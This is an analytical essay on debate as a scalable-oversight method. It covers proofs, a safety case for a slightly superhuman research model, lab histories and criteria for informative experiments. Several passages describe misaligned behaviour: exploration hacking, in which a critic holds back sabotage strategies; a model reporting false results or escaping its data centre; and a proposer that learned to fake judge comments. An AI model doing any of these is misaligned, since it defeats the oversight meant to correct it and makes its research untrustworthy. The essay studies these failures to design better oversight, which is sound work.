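In the dam example, Bob can say that each of the hundred steps has a 99% chance of being right. Like Bob, Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, so she can't tell which of his estimates are wrong and challenge one. If she hides the flaw again among another hundred claims in the next round, his estimate will be off by at most 1/100², or 0.01%. His estimates give the whole argument only a 37% chance of being right if the steps are independent (0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times), so the judge has no reason to accept it.

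But a sound argument of the same form fails too. The theorem assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. A chain of a hundred necessary steps isn't stable, but an argument from a hundred independent measurements would be if any sixty were enough to establish that the dam is safe. Bob could give each measurement 99% and the conclusion would still be practically certain. The honest Alice must also know how to correctly answer the smaller claims she relies on.

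Buhl and colleagues point out that the protocol returns no answer when stability fails, so instability doesn't lead to false answers. But the protocol would be of little use if most important questions were unstable. Nobody knows how many research questions have enough independent evidence behind them, which seems to me the most important open question about the protocol.

The latest theoretical result concerns the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits (single ones and zeros) of the debate that the judge has to read to decide it correctly grows only with the logarithm of the size of the question. If a circuit of s simple logical operations could compute the answer, log s + 3 bits are enough. That is about 33 bits for a circuit with a billion operations,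 and only about ten more for a circuit a thousand times larger.

So in principle, human time need not limit debate. But the theorem counts the bits a judge reads, not how hard they are to assess, and assumes she assesses them correctly. If a judge has a 1% chance of getting each of 33 independent bits wrong, she has a 28% chance of making at least one mistake. Skilled debaters would also steer the debate towards the bits she tends to get wrong.

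These are all proofs about idealised players. The main experiments with language models, including Google DeepMind's, didn't use any of these protocols. Their debaters argued about a whole answer instead of dividing it into smaller and smaller claims. Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove that today's oversight methods would work, even in a simplified model of an AI with superhuman heuristics.

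### The safety case as a chain of premises

Buhl and colleagues show what else a developer would have to establish. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. They imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy of the model answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another spends perhaps 12 hours at a time in an offline data centre, doing work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

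The company trains the model through debate, then keeps running debates and retraining it while it is in use. This makes the model safe only if all of the following premises hold.

| Premise | What the experiments show |
|---|---|
| Training brings both debaters close to their best play | Google DeepMind's proposer stayed near its peak accuracy, but neither player had necessarily found its best strategy |
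| Neither debater holds back good strategies during training | Almost nothing |
| A model that plays well is mostly honest, because obfuscated arguments don't win | Barnes's experiments are evidence against this for ordinary debate |
| The human judgments behind the reward are good enough | Only indirect evidence, mostly from non-experts judging general topics |
| The model stays honest in use as long as training continues | Nothing |
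| A small proportion of errors can't cause a disaster | Nothing, since this depends on how the company uses the model |

The second premise concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy to keep training from reinforcing it. For example, a critic might never mention a certain kind of research sabotage so that later models can still carry it out. Training can't reward a criticism that the critic never makes. The debates would look as if both players had reached their best play, and the proposer would learn that this kind of sabotage goes unpunished.

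One test Buhl and colleagues suggest is to train Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If her reward then fell sharply, the original training must have missed some strong attacks. But if Bob kept holding back, the test wouldn't reveal those attacks. The researchers say they don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking, although they are optimistic about finding a way. Google DeepMind's test with a proposer told to give wrong answers doesn't rule it out either, since that model had no reason to resist the training.

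The last premise is what Buhl and colleagues, following Christiano, call a low-stakes setting. They require that the greatest possible loss from a single decision, multiplied by the number of decisions the model makes before retraining, be small compared with everything at stake. If a bad decision wastes at most $1,000 and the company retrains the model after every 50 decisions, a new kind of bad behaviour can cost up to $50,000 before training starts to correct it. The setting is not low-stakes if a single decision could let the model escape from the data centre, because retraining would come too late.

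The stakes matter because debate can at best limit how often the model is wrong, and a dishonest model could choose when to be wrong. With an error rate of 1%, a model that makes 10,000 decisions can still use 100 of them for sabotage. The offline data centre, the regular resets and the exclusion of questions about values are meant to limit the combined damage from these errors.

Debate experiments can't establish that such precautions work. Researchers could test them separately by instructing a model to cause as much damage as possible from inside a similar data centre.

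Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can currently make a strong argument for safety from their sketch. They also assume the model is not extremely superhuman. Even if every premise held, the argument would cover only a slightly superhuman model with a restricted job. Extending it to a much more capable model or to high-stakes decisions would take further work.

### Yudkowsky, Byrnes and Irving

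Some researchers doubt that these gaps can be filled. At a conference in August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI is likely to be catastrophic. According to *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky began by suggesting that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superhuman systems. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

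One of the sceptics' older arguments is about what kind of AI could win a useful debate. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) discusses whether an AI that solves scientific problems would have to contain something like a mind that works backwards from its goals. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, drew a similar objection to debate from this discussion. If the debaters plan in order to win, they will probably think of attacking the judge or their opponent instead of arguing better, but if they don't plan, they probably won't be good enough at research to be worth supervising.

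Training experiments give some support to the first half of this objection. Under RLAIF, Google DeepMind's proposer learned to fake comments from the judge, which is a crude attack on the judging process. It didn't learn to do this when it had an opponent and a word limit, so debate can block at least some attacks. But an opponent's reply wouldn't help if a superhuman debater could win over or compromise the judge with its first message. The second half of the objection is harder to test, since it depends on how capable an AI can become without pursuing goals.

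Irving argues for continuing because he expects a sharp change when models pass human ability, and he distrusts the assumption that good behaviour will carry over. His case doesn't depend on the experiments showing that debate will work. He told 80,000 Hours about Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot that had learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems.

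Irving also compared a weak judge to a weak opponent in Go. A program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that exploit that opponent's mistakes, and loses badly to a strong player. He is a fairly strong amateur and says his own play gets worse when he spends too long playing much weaker people. A model that trains for long enough against a judge that doesn't improve would similarly learn to exploit that judge's mistakes.

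So Irving and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether researchers can find something better in time. Irving thinks they can use mathematics to study obstacles that haven't yet appeared in models, and design small experiments that reproduce them. At Resolution, his new organisation, he hopes to identify which training methods fail in theory and which survive. He also thinks good behaviour might be self-reinforcing. A model close enough to good could help train a better one, whereas a slightly worse one could lead to more and more reward hacking.

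In the 2018 paper, Irving and his coauthors hoped that debate would reduce capability only slightly. Irving now accepts that safe methods might be several times slower than unsafe ones. He says developers might be able to use a method that is 2 to 10 times slower during a temporary pause, but that this would be hard if they were racing one another.

### Judging only the next generation

People may not need to supervise a superintelligence directly. They could supervise a model slightly more capable than themselves, that model could judge debates between models slightly more capable than it is, and so on. Debate would then have to work only across the gap between one generation and the next, which is much closer to what researchers have tested.

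The best evidence that debate would work on superhuman systems is that Claude Opus 4.5 judged puzzle solutions by Opus 4.6 more accurately with a critic's help. But Opus 4.5 was still wrong 19% of the time, and the critic was not trying to mislead it, so the result doesn't show that the older model would be a safe source of reward for training the newer one.

Engels and colleagues worked out when a chain of overseers should help. Call the total gap in general ability G, the number of steps n, and the overseer's advantage over an equally capable AI a, all except n in Elo points. If overseers and their opponents gain equally from general ability, the probability that every step succeeds is:

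1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − a)/400))^n

The table applies this formula to an 800-point gap. In the middle column, the overseer has a 400-point advantage and would beat an equally capable AI ten times out of eleven. In the last column, it has no advantage.

| Steps | Overseer has an advantage | No advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Dividing the gap into four steps makes success much more likely if the judge has an advantage, but using eight gives the chain more chances to fail. Adding steps when the judge has no advantage only makes success less likely. The generation-by-generation plan therefore works only if debate gives the judge a large advantage over an AI of about its own ability, and the evidence for that is poor. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, debate reduced the accuracy of the judge that was as capable as the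 debaters. In Elasky and colleagues' programming experiments, a judge as large as the debaters gained little or nothing from debate.

The formula also treats the steps as independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real errors might compound. If a model learned to hide one kind of sabotage, it might reward its successor for hiding it too. Every later judge would then miss the same sabotage, and the debates could look increasingly successful.

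Even fairly reliable steps carry a large combined risk if a failure is permanent. Suppose a developer trains a new generation every six months, with a 10% chance each time of losing control for good. The chance of still being in control falls to one half after about 3.3 years, by the formula Engels and colleagues give for repeated risks.

Yudkowsky challenges supporters of plans like this to name a simple principle that stops bad judgments from producing bad models, which then make more bad judgments. Supporters reply that checking an answer is often easier than producing it, so a judge can train a model somewhat more capable than itself. Elasky and colleagues' debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, even in the pairings where debate didn't help.

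According to Irving, a perfectly aligned superintelligence could supervise the training of all its predecessors, perhaps even with today's methods. The difficulty is that developers have to start with the weaker models, and he said "We just don't know" whether those can guide the stronger ones well enough.

Christiano, who helped propose debate in 2018, seems to put some weight on the shorter version of the plan. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview from November 2026, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes that AIs will work out a solution. People would then have to judge whether that solution was right, which is the kind of fuzzy task they wanted debate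 for.

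## Which laboratories kept working on debate, which did less, and why?

Among the large AI companies, Google DeepMind has the clearest record of continued work on debate. It published major experiments in 2024 and 2026 and plans more. OpenAI proposed debate, and Anthropic made it the main part of its scalable oversight research in 2023, but how much either did later is less clear. Much of the recent work comes from small groups outside the companies. Publications are an imperfect guide, because a company can train models with debate without announcing it, and a large experiment can take years to publish.

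### OpenAI

When OpenAI announced debate in May 2018, Irving and colleagues wrote that language models were not yet good enough to test it. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Christiano and Alec Radford had tried and failed to train language models on human feedback in the summer of 2017.

So people played the debaters. In one game, two players saw a photograph and argued about whether it showed a cat or a dog, in front of a judge who couldn't see it. They could lie, but each could also show the judge one pixel, which they couldn't fake. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small green patch is the cat's eye. Bob is claiming the animal is a dog, so he needs another explanation for the patch and says it's a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show above or below the patch. They argue about smaller and smaller details until one pixel can settle the dispute. The honest player usually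 won these informal games. To keep the games fair, the researchers limited how fast the judge could ask for information, since a detailed lie takes effort to invent.

In 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell argued that AI safety needed social scientists to help with experiments on people. Irving also hired Beth Barnes, whose experiments stalled because of obfuscated arguments.

Irving went on to lead a team at DeepMind, and Amodei became chief executive of Anthropic. OpenAI kept parts of the idea in its later research. It trained critique models, which point out flaws in another model's answer, and studied prover-verifier games, in which a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker one can check. Neither method has two AIs argue back and forth before a judge.

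Obfuscated arguments may have made OpenAI give up on the full game, but the timing fits the departure of debate's inventors equally well. Irving describes how the experiments got stuck but doesn't say that OpenAI changed direction as a result.

### Anthropic and New York University

By 2023 the centre of the work had moved to a group spread across Anthropic and New York University (NYU). In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described debate as the group's "primary scalable-oversight agenda", which he had written with Tamera Lanham of Anthropic.

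Their version differed from the 2018 proposal. Researchers would train the judge as well as the debaters, using questions with known answers. The judge would weigh the whole argument instead of following it down to a single disputed point. Anthropic's autumn 2023 update says this should make debate less brittle, although some questions would take enormous resources to settle and others might be impossible to settle. The judge could also leave a debate undecided if neither side made a complete case, which was meant to reduce the problem of obfuscated arguments.

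The update also says that earlier attempts at Anthropic had struggled because the models didn't engage with what their opponents said and couldn't stay coherent over several rounds, so the team settled for one argument from each side. Ansh Radhakrishnan, who wrote the update, concluded that debate showed promise in a simple setting. He considered the shortage of different kinds of task the biggest bottleneck, and wanted to add many more before bringing in human judges. He also wanted to test whether debate still worked when the models were already scheming against their overseers.

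In his slides, Bowman put off the most demanding tests, full demonstrations with AI debaters, until better models existed. His group had helped build GPQA, a set of science questions that people with doctoral training in another field find hard even with a search engine. GPT-4 with search answered 39% of them correctly.

Some of the plans went ahead. Bowman and Radhakrishnan co-wrote Khan and colleagues' 2024 study, which included human judges. At NYU, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an open model to debate.

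It is less clear what Anthropic did after that. In 2026 it published experiments in which AI agents did alignment research. The agents trained models to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy, and their best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. The experiments show that Anthropic had another approach to alignment research, but not that it had dropped debate or moved the people working on it to the new project. The 2023 documents don't explain any later reduction either, because both call for more work on debate.

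In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael (2024) of the NYU group was more explicit about why he was looking at other approaches. He said that models weren't very good at debating or judging, and he expected debate to need as much investment as companies already put into reinforcement learning from human feedback before it could compete. That would take a lot of human judging and computing power, so he thought organisations with those resources might be best placed to do this work.

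He had also become interested in a problem that debate doesn't solve. Suppose a manager asks an AI to shorten a report. A debate might establish whether the short version is accurate, but she may have wanted a version that would persuade her board. Or she may want it now and later decide she shouldn't have. An overseer who sees only her instruction can't reward the AI for doing what she meant, or what she would want on reflection. Michael rejected the argument that people could solve alignment by asking a truthful AI what to do. He was looking for collaborators to study how an AI could help people work out what they want without manipulating them.

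So a researcher can turn to other questions while still believing that debate works. Michael didn't leave the subject entirely, since Elasky's team thanked him for his help in 2026.

### Google DeepMind

Irving led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, as he wrote in *Why I joined AISI*, and left the company in December 2023. Debate research continued there without him, and the study with finished models came out in 2024. Michael called its lack of positive results "a little bit disappointing". In April 2025, Google DeepMind's published approach to the safety of advanced AI still included debate as a way for AIs to help people supervise other AIs. The company published its training experiment in August 2026.

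Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and Jonah Brown-Cohen co-wrote both experimental papers, so at least part of the team kept working on debate. The mixed results of 2024 didn't end the work. If anything, they gave the team a reason to run the next experiment, because the researchers had said that tests on finished models reveal little about debate as a training method. The main text of the 2026 paper doesn't explain why the training experiment took two more years. The company may have worked on it throughout, or stopped and started again.

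The team is now fairly optimistic publicly. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely to keep preventing reward hacking as models improve than alternatives such as updating the reward model during training, because debate uses the trained model's own growing ability to help the judge. They also think companies might naturally use each generation of models to judge the next, the situation their experiment imitates. They plan to continue, and list fuzzy tasks, scheming and deception as future work.

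The same paper lists drawbacks that could put other companies off. Besides slowing learning, debate makes the software more complicated. Giving each player its own model, so that learning one role doesn't interfere with the other, would double the memory required.

### The UK AI Security Institute and Resolution

Irving officially started at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in April 2024. A year later, the institute had an alignment team with debate at the centre of its plans. Buhl and colleagues announced that the team aimed to "dramatically scale up" debate research relevant to superintelligence. UK AISI described its "initial focus" as using scalable oversight to train honest AI systems, using theory to predict where training would end up and experiments to check those predictions.

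The safety case was partly a way to organise this work. In his April 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, team member Jacob Pfau explained that dividing one broad claim about safety into smaller problems lets different groups work on them at the same time. For example, one group might look for ways round obfuscated arguments while another studies exploration hacking.

The phrase "initial focus" suggests that the team always meant to broaden its work, and its publications did become more varied. UK AISI lists the paper on prover-estimator debate in June 2025, one in October on suppressing unwanted traits by eliciting them during training, and one in December on whether models that evaluate themselves learn to game their own scores. Three papers are too few to show a change of priorities, and the last is closely related to scalable oversight.

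A larger change came in 2026, when Irving left AISI to start a nonprofit. In *Reflections on AISI*, he gives family reasons for moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area and calls AISI his favourite job so far. He gave 80,000 Hours the same explanation. He doesn't suggest in either account that disappointing results contributed to his decision.

The nonprofit, where Irving is chief scientist, launched as Sequent. It changed its name to Resolution two weeks later because the founders had discovered a formal verification startup called Sequent that was about a month older, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

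The founders also include Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from AISI's alignment team, and more of their colleagues joined them. As a result, AISI has probably lost much of its experience with debate, although Irving still advises it. The rest of the founding team comes from Timaeus, a research group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn.

Resolution has far more money than debate research has usually had. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million of base funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. But most of that money may go to other work, because scalable oversight is one of several research areas at Resolution, and debate is only one method within it.

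Resolution's *Sequent scale and automation* gives a reason for combining these areas. A proof that perfect debaters are honest is useless if ordinary training never produces such debaters, and whether it does depends on how neural networks learn. Progress in learning theory could therefore fill a gap in the case for debate.

Irving, debate's best-known advocate, seems to have changed his position accordingly and now treats debate as one component of a solution. He expects some combination of scalable oversight, learning theory and research on models' personalities to work, and he wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that no single approach is "all that likely to work".

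### Smaller groups

Arcadia Alignment appears to be the team of eight that Arcadia Impact describes in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*. It is based in London and works closely with AISI's alignment team. Arcadia Alignment chose debate because it thinks companies are increasingly likely to train models with similar methods. It worries that models will become convincing faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to check. Its experiment with best-of-N sampling was the first in a planned series on debate training. The team next wants to try tasks that are harder to verify and debates that split a problem into smaller claims.

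Palaestra Research, where Ethan Elasky and Frank Nakasako work, started from the observation that current training has made models very good at tasks a program can check but has left them weaker at fuzzier work, such as designing scientific experiments. Elasky and colleagues have so far tested only models that were already trained. They want to move on to tasks that resemble AI research, study how training affects debaters, and deliberately make debate fail to test the theory behind it.

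Lennie Wells and Joan Velja trained debaters during the MATS research fellowship. Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, say they were mainly interested in training AIs to be honest alignment researchers, because those AIs' work may determine how well later models behave. Small groups can now afford this kind of training. One training step used 512 debates and cost about $2.50, so a run of 100 steps cost about $250. In 2023, Anthropic's team ran cheaper tests first because it expected reinforcement learning to be expensive and slow. Comparing four versions of a debate three times each would still cost about $3,000, and larger models could cost ten times as much.

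These groups are less independent than they may seem, because some share people or a funder. Pfau worked at AISI, is an author of Arcadia Alignment's study, helped supervise Wells and Velja, and co-founded Resolution. Coefficient Giving supports Palaestra and is Resolution's only funder so far. It also helped fund the NYU experiments under its former name, Open Philanthropy. If a few people or one funder lost interest, much of the research outside the companies could stop at once. Shared advisers may also lead the groups to overlook the same problems, though these advisers have made it easier to exchange drafts and results.

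### Why effort moved

The best-documented cause of delay is that models were too weak. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and NYU all mentioned the problem at the time, before anyone had to justify dropping debate. Models have since become much better. By May 2026, Elasky and colleagues listed graduate-level science among the things that models do well, so Bowman's reason for waiting no longer applied. Current models still struggle with long exchanges, which is a good reason to postpone long debates but not short ones.

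Disappointing results do not fully explain why some laboratories did less work on debate. Anthropic's 2023 results were modest but encouraging, and the 2024 study that Bowman and Radhakrishnan worked on was more positive. Google DeepMind had the most discouraging results of the companies but kept working on debate. Mixed findings could still have made debate harder to justify when it competed with other projects for staff and computing power, but this is a guess, because the companies made these decisions in private.

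Departures better explain where the work happened. Irving has worked on debate at OpenAI, DeepMind, AISI and now Resolution, and OpenAI lost two of the original paper's three authors to competitors. Yet Google DeepMind continued for years after Irving left, presumably because other people there already knew the subject. AISI is a harder test of whether a lab can continue the work after people leave, since several members of its team left together.

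The rise of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may have influenced how much laboratories worked on debate, though nobody quoted here has confirmed this. Once companies found that they could quickly improve models on mathematics and code with automatic checkers, they had less need for a complicated judge on those tasks. The timing roughly fits, because OpenAI released o1, its first model to rely heavily on this kind of training, in September 2024. But checkers don't help with fuzzy tasks, so their success elsewhere makes the need for a way to train models on those tasks more obvious. RLVR has also made debate easier to study, since researchers can borrow its training methods and compare debate with it.

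Irving also suspects that companies have used models' critiques of their own work as a reward since o1, although he says he doesn't know for certain. If so, they may have adopted a simpler method related to debate without publishing much about it. A single critic provided most of the benefit in several experiments, so a company could reasonably decide that full debate wasn't worth the extra effort.

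The remaining explanation is that laboratories turned to more urgent problems. Resolution's founders argue that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental, and that researchers there feel drawn to problems with current models. Irving adds that companies concentrate on what they are best placed to do, such as studying their newest models, and that "a dose of groupthink" makes this seem like the only important work. He knows these companies well, but he is also recruiting researchers and raising money for an alternative to them.

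Some independent evidence supports his view. On the final slide of his 2023 talk on debate, Bowman invited people to discuss "next-generation responsible scaling policies", the rules by which companies decide what precautions their models need. Irving also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed systems that monitor their models for misbehaviour, which neither had when AISI began studying the subject. Such work protects models already in use, whereas debate is mostly meant for models that don't exist yet.

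If Anthropic did reduce its work on debate, it seems more likely to have done so to work on urgent problems than because of bad results. But the evidence is one slide, a list of later projects and the opinion of someone who has never worked there.

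## Which experiments tell us most, and what results would change minds?

Researchers can run only a few large debate experiments, so it matters which ones they choose. An experiment is informative if its result would probably depend on whether debate scales, meaning whether training under debate keeps favouring true answers as the debaters become much more capable than the judge. Running an experiment carefully doesn't help much if it would probably come out the same way in both cases.

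### Two results and one sceptical reader

Bayes' rule quantifies this idea. The updated odds that debate scales are the starting odds multiplied by the probability of the result if debate scales, divided by its probability if debate doesn't. If a reader initially gives debate a 20% chance of scaling, the starting odds are 1 to 4. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Result | Probability if debate scales | Probability if it doesn't | Ratio | Reader's new estimate |
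|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate helps a judge who can't see the text | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 22% |
| Debate doesn't help that judge | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 8% |
| Answers stay accurate under debate training but get worse under RLAIF | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Debate training shows no such advantage | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 11% |

In the third row, odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. In the first row, the estimate barely moves, because a debater who can quote a story the judge can't see will usually help the judge whether or not debate scales, so only a failure would have been surprising.

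Repeating an easy test doesn't help much either. Ten successes like the one in the first row would provide about as much evidence as one training success, but only if they were independent. Experiments on hidden stories aren't independent, because they share an alternative explanation, that judges do well because they can trust the quotes. The tenth success therefore adds much less than the first.

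### What a good test needs

A result can separate the two hypotheses only if the experiment rules out the easier explanations for it. That takes roughly six things:

1. The baseline is fair, so debate doesn't win merely because the other method had less help or less tuning.
2. The models have not mastered the task, so a critic has real errors to find.
3. The debaters face real pressure to win, from training or at least from heavy selection.
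4. Training doesn't use the correct answers.
5. The judge sees everything the debaters see but is less able to reason about it.
6. There are enough questions and training runs to distinguish a gain from luck.

Mathematics meets the second condition less well than it seems to. Elasky and colleagues collected olympiad problems published in the previous few months, so that models could not have memorised the answers, but the models still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. A critic who exposes a false step in such a solution hasn't shown that the answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues see a related weakness in their own training experiment. Their judge rules on the final answer, so when it finds a flaw in the reasoning it may have to solve the problem itself, which is much harder than confirming the flaw. Elasky and colleagues want to switch to mathematics marked against a rubric,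 where each item is a separate claim that a judge can check.

Hidden text can make training look worse than it is, as well as better. The blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examined a study that reported that training on human feedback makes models better at misleading people. In one of the study's set-ups, the reward model was given a question, two answers and an argument, but not the story they were about. It could not reward correctness, so the misleading arguments may be weak evidence about ordinary training.

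Researchers can easily underestimate how much data they need. If two methods each get about 74% of answers right, researchers need roughly 7,500 independent questions per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of 10 points, they need about 300. Testing both methods on the same questions reduces these numbers, but repeated attempts at one question don't count as new questions.

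### Why a judge's accuracy can mislead

The fair baseline is the hardest condition to meet, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues built a benchmark to deal with it. They imagine a judge who believes whatever the AI says. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate. But the judge would score zero on their measure of the incentive to be truthful, because the AI would be rewarded just as much for lying.

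When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever of them is the AI under study. The incentive score then depends only on how strongly the judge believes the true answer, so accuracy is a reasonable guide to it. In consultancy, which uses a single AI, accuracy also depends on how often the AI lies, and the experimenter has to assume a rate. Comparing debate with consultancy by accuracy alone therefore relies on a guess about how honest future AIs will be.

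The team tried the benchmark on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and some of the debaters had a calculator. The results use a version of the score based on squared errors. By the team's formula, this score is twice the difference between the judge's two beliefs, so its maximum is 2.

| How the judge decides | Score |
|---|---|
| After a debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
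| Without any argument | 1.24 |
| After one unopposed argument | 1.23 |
| After questioning a consultant (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Beating consultancy was an easy test here, since a judge who ignored the AI altogether also beat it by a wide margin. Debate's advantage over that judge was much smaller than its advantage over consultancy. Questioning the consultant also seems to have made the judge easier to manipulate, because a single argument without questions misled the judge far less.

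More persuasive debaters had a stronger incentive to be truthful, which the researchers consider promising. But the same trend was even steeper when the judge read one unopposed argument, so it isn't much of a reason to prefer debate. NYU's Alignment Research Group similarly reported, in an early write-up of its training experiments, that judges became more accurate as debaters improved, and that baselines without debate's distinctive features could reproduce the effect.

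The benchmark also has limits. It used one judge, and the models lied only because the researchers told them to. It also reports averages, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues want future work to look at the worst cases. A method that rewards honesty on 99 problems and sabotage on the hundredth could be more dangerous than one with a mediocre score on all 100.

### Rating the experiments

The table rates the main experiments with AI debaters against the six conditions. The ratings are my own, and "partly" covers a wide range. The table leaves out the studies of human judges, which test whether people can give good verdicts rather than how training affects the debaters.

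| Experiment | Fair baseline | Task not mastered | Pressure to win | Truth withheld | Capability gap | Enough data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arnesen and colleagues (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Elasky and colleagues (2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No training | Yes | Partly |
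| Wells and colleagues (2026) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arcadia Alignment (2026) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

I would put Google DeepMind's 2026 training experiment first because it is the only one that fully combines a hard task, trained debaters and a capability gap. It also supplied evidence that Michael had asked for in October 2024, when he said that debate had so far made supervisors more accurate, whereas the goal was to make the trained models more accurate. The experiment's baseline is only partly fair because debate also trained more slowly than RLAIF. The data are also limited, since the experiment compared three pooled RLAIF runs with four pooled debate runs that differed in their word limits or instructions.

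Wells and colleagues' experiment is the second most informative, because it produced the failure one would expect if debate doesn't scale. They blame the rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and speaks last, and they expected similar behaviour with other models and tasks. Google DeepMind's results fit that prediction in runs without a word limit, but mostly not in runs with a limit. Wells and colleagues caution against giving much weight to their positive result, because they ran each condition once and had not yet compared the trained critic with a fixed one.

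The experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Arcadia Alignment share third place. Elasky and colleagues successfully tested something debate needs, but their critics were not competing with the proposer, so they would quite likely have had the same success even if debate fails once critics are trained to win. Arcadia Alignment found that stronger critics added nothing, which could matter a great deal because it would suggest that any benefit of debate doesn't come from the contest itself. However, the team calls this finding inconclusive because the experiment had only 28 questions.

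Of the 2024 studies, Arnesen and colleagues' is the most useful, because it showed that hearing two unopposed cases is nearly as good as hearing a debate. Kenton and colleagues' study comes next, and Khan and colleagues' last. The Khan study had plenty of data, but both hypotheses predict its main positive result.

A good objection to putting Google DeepMind's experiment first is that the gap between the judge and the proposer was small. The judge started out about as good at the problems as the proposer, and the two models had similar designs and training data. Debate could easily work across a gap that small and still fail across a large one. A sceptic might therefore think the result had a 50% chance of occurring even if debate doesn't scale, instead of the 20% in the example above. The reader's estimate that debate scales would then rise only from 20% to 23%.

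The researchers could also see accuracy collapse in the runs without a word limit, and a developer working on a fuzzy task could not. (The developer could still notice that the critic was winning almost every debate.)

I think this objection is right about how much the result should change anyone's mind. But it doesn't change the ranking of the experiments much, because none of the others tested a trained debater across a wider gap on a task the debater had not mastered.

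### Fuzzy tasks with sealed answers

Some researchers have said what further results would change people's minds, and I attribute those views to them. The other experimental designs and predictions below are my own inferences.

Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether debate's benefits carry over to tasks without checkable answers. In their post about the experiment, they suggest training a small model with a small judge, then scoring the answers with a more powerful model that wasn't used in training. This would take fairly little compute, but the powerful model might favor the same confident writing as the small judge.

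Using questions whose answers nobody knows yet would avoid that problem. Researchers could collect several thousand experiments that laboratories have planned but not yet run. The proposer would predict each outcome and explain which design would best test the hypothesis. Researchers would train one model with debate and another with RLAIF, and would score neither until the results arrived. This would also help with a difficulty that Wells and colleagues describe, that developers have already trained their models heavily on many of the datasets that are easy to score.

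If debate scales, the debate-trained model's predictions should improve and then hold steady, even if the RLAIF model's predictions get worse while the judge's approval of it rises. If both models get worse at the same rate, debate has failed at the job developers most want it for. I can't think of a result that should lower confidence in debate more. Predictions are easier to score than research plans, so a success would need to be followed by a second stage in which laboratories carry out a random sample of the designs.

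Evidence against debate could come before that stage. Arcadia Alignment thinks that if debate training can't improve answers on checkable tasks, it almost certainly won't improve them on fuzzy ones. Success on checkable tasks wouldn't show that debate works on fuzzy ones.

### Longer critiques and wider gaps

Google DeepMind's success depended on short critiques, so an obvious next step is to repeat the experiment with limits of 150, 500 and 2,000 words, and with no limit. The problems should include subtle errors that take a page to explain. Without a tight word limit, researchers would need another way to restrain the critic. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising it when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such patches would produce robust rules or an endless series of new exploits.

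If debate scales, accuracy should rise as critics face fewer limits. If it doesn't, the critic will probably win nearly every debate again and the proposer will stop learning. Kenton and colleagues already expect judge hacking by default, so another collapse would change few minds. A stable run with no limits on the critic would be much more informative.

A separate experiment should widen the gap in ability between proposer and judge in steps. Researchers could keep one judge and use debate to train five proposers of increasing ability against it. They should measure how far each falls short of a similar model trained with RLVR. Comparing debate only with RLAIF could mislead, because RLAIF may do so badly across wide gaps that debate looks increasingly good by comparison, even if its own results are getting worse.

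Shortfalls of 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4 percentage points across the five proposers would be good evidence that debate can cope with a growing gap. Shortfalls of 3, 4, 8, 15 and 30 points would suggest that the 2026 success was limited to a narrow range of gaps. After seeing the results for the first three proposers, researchers should publish a forecast of the shortfalls for the last two, because a method that fails without warning is more dangerous than one that fails where they expect it to.

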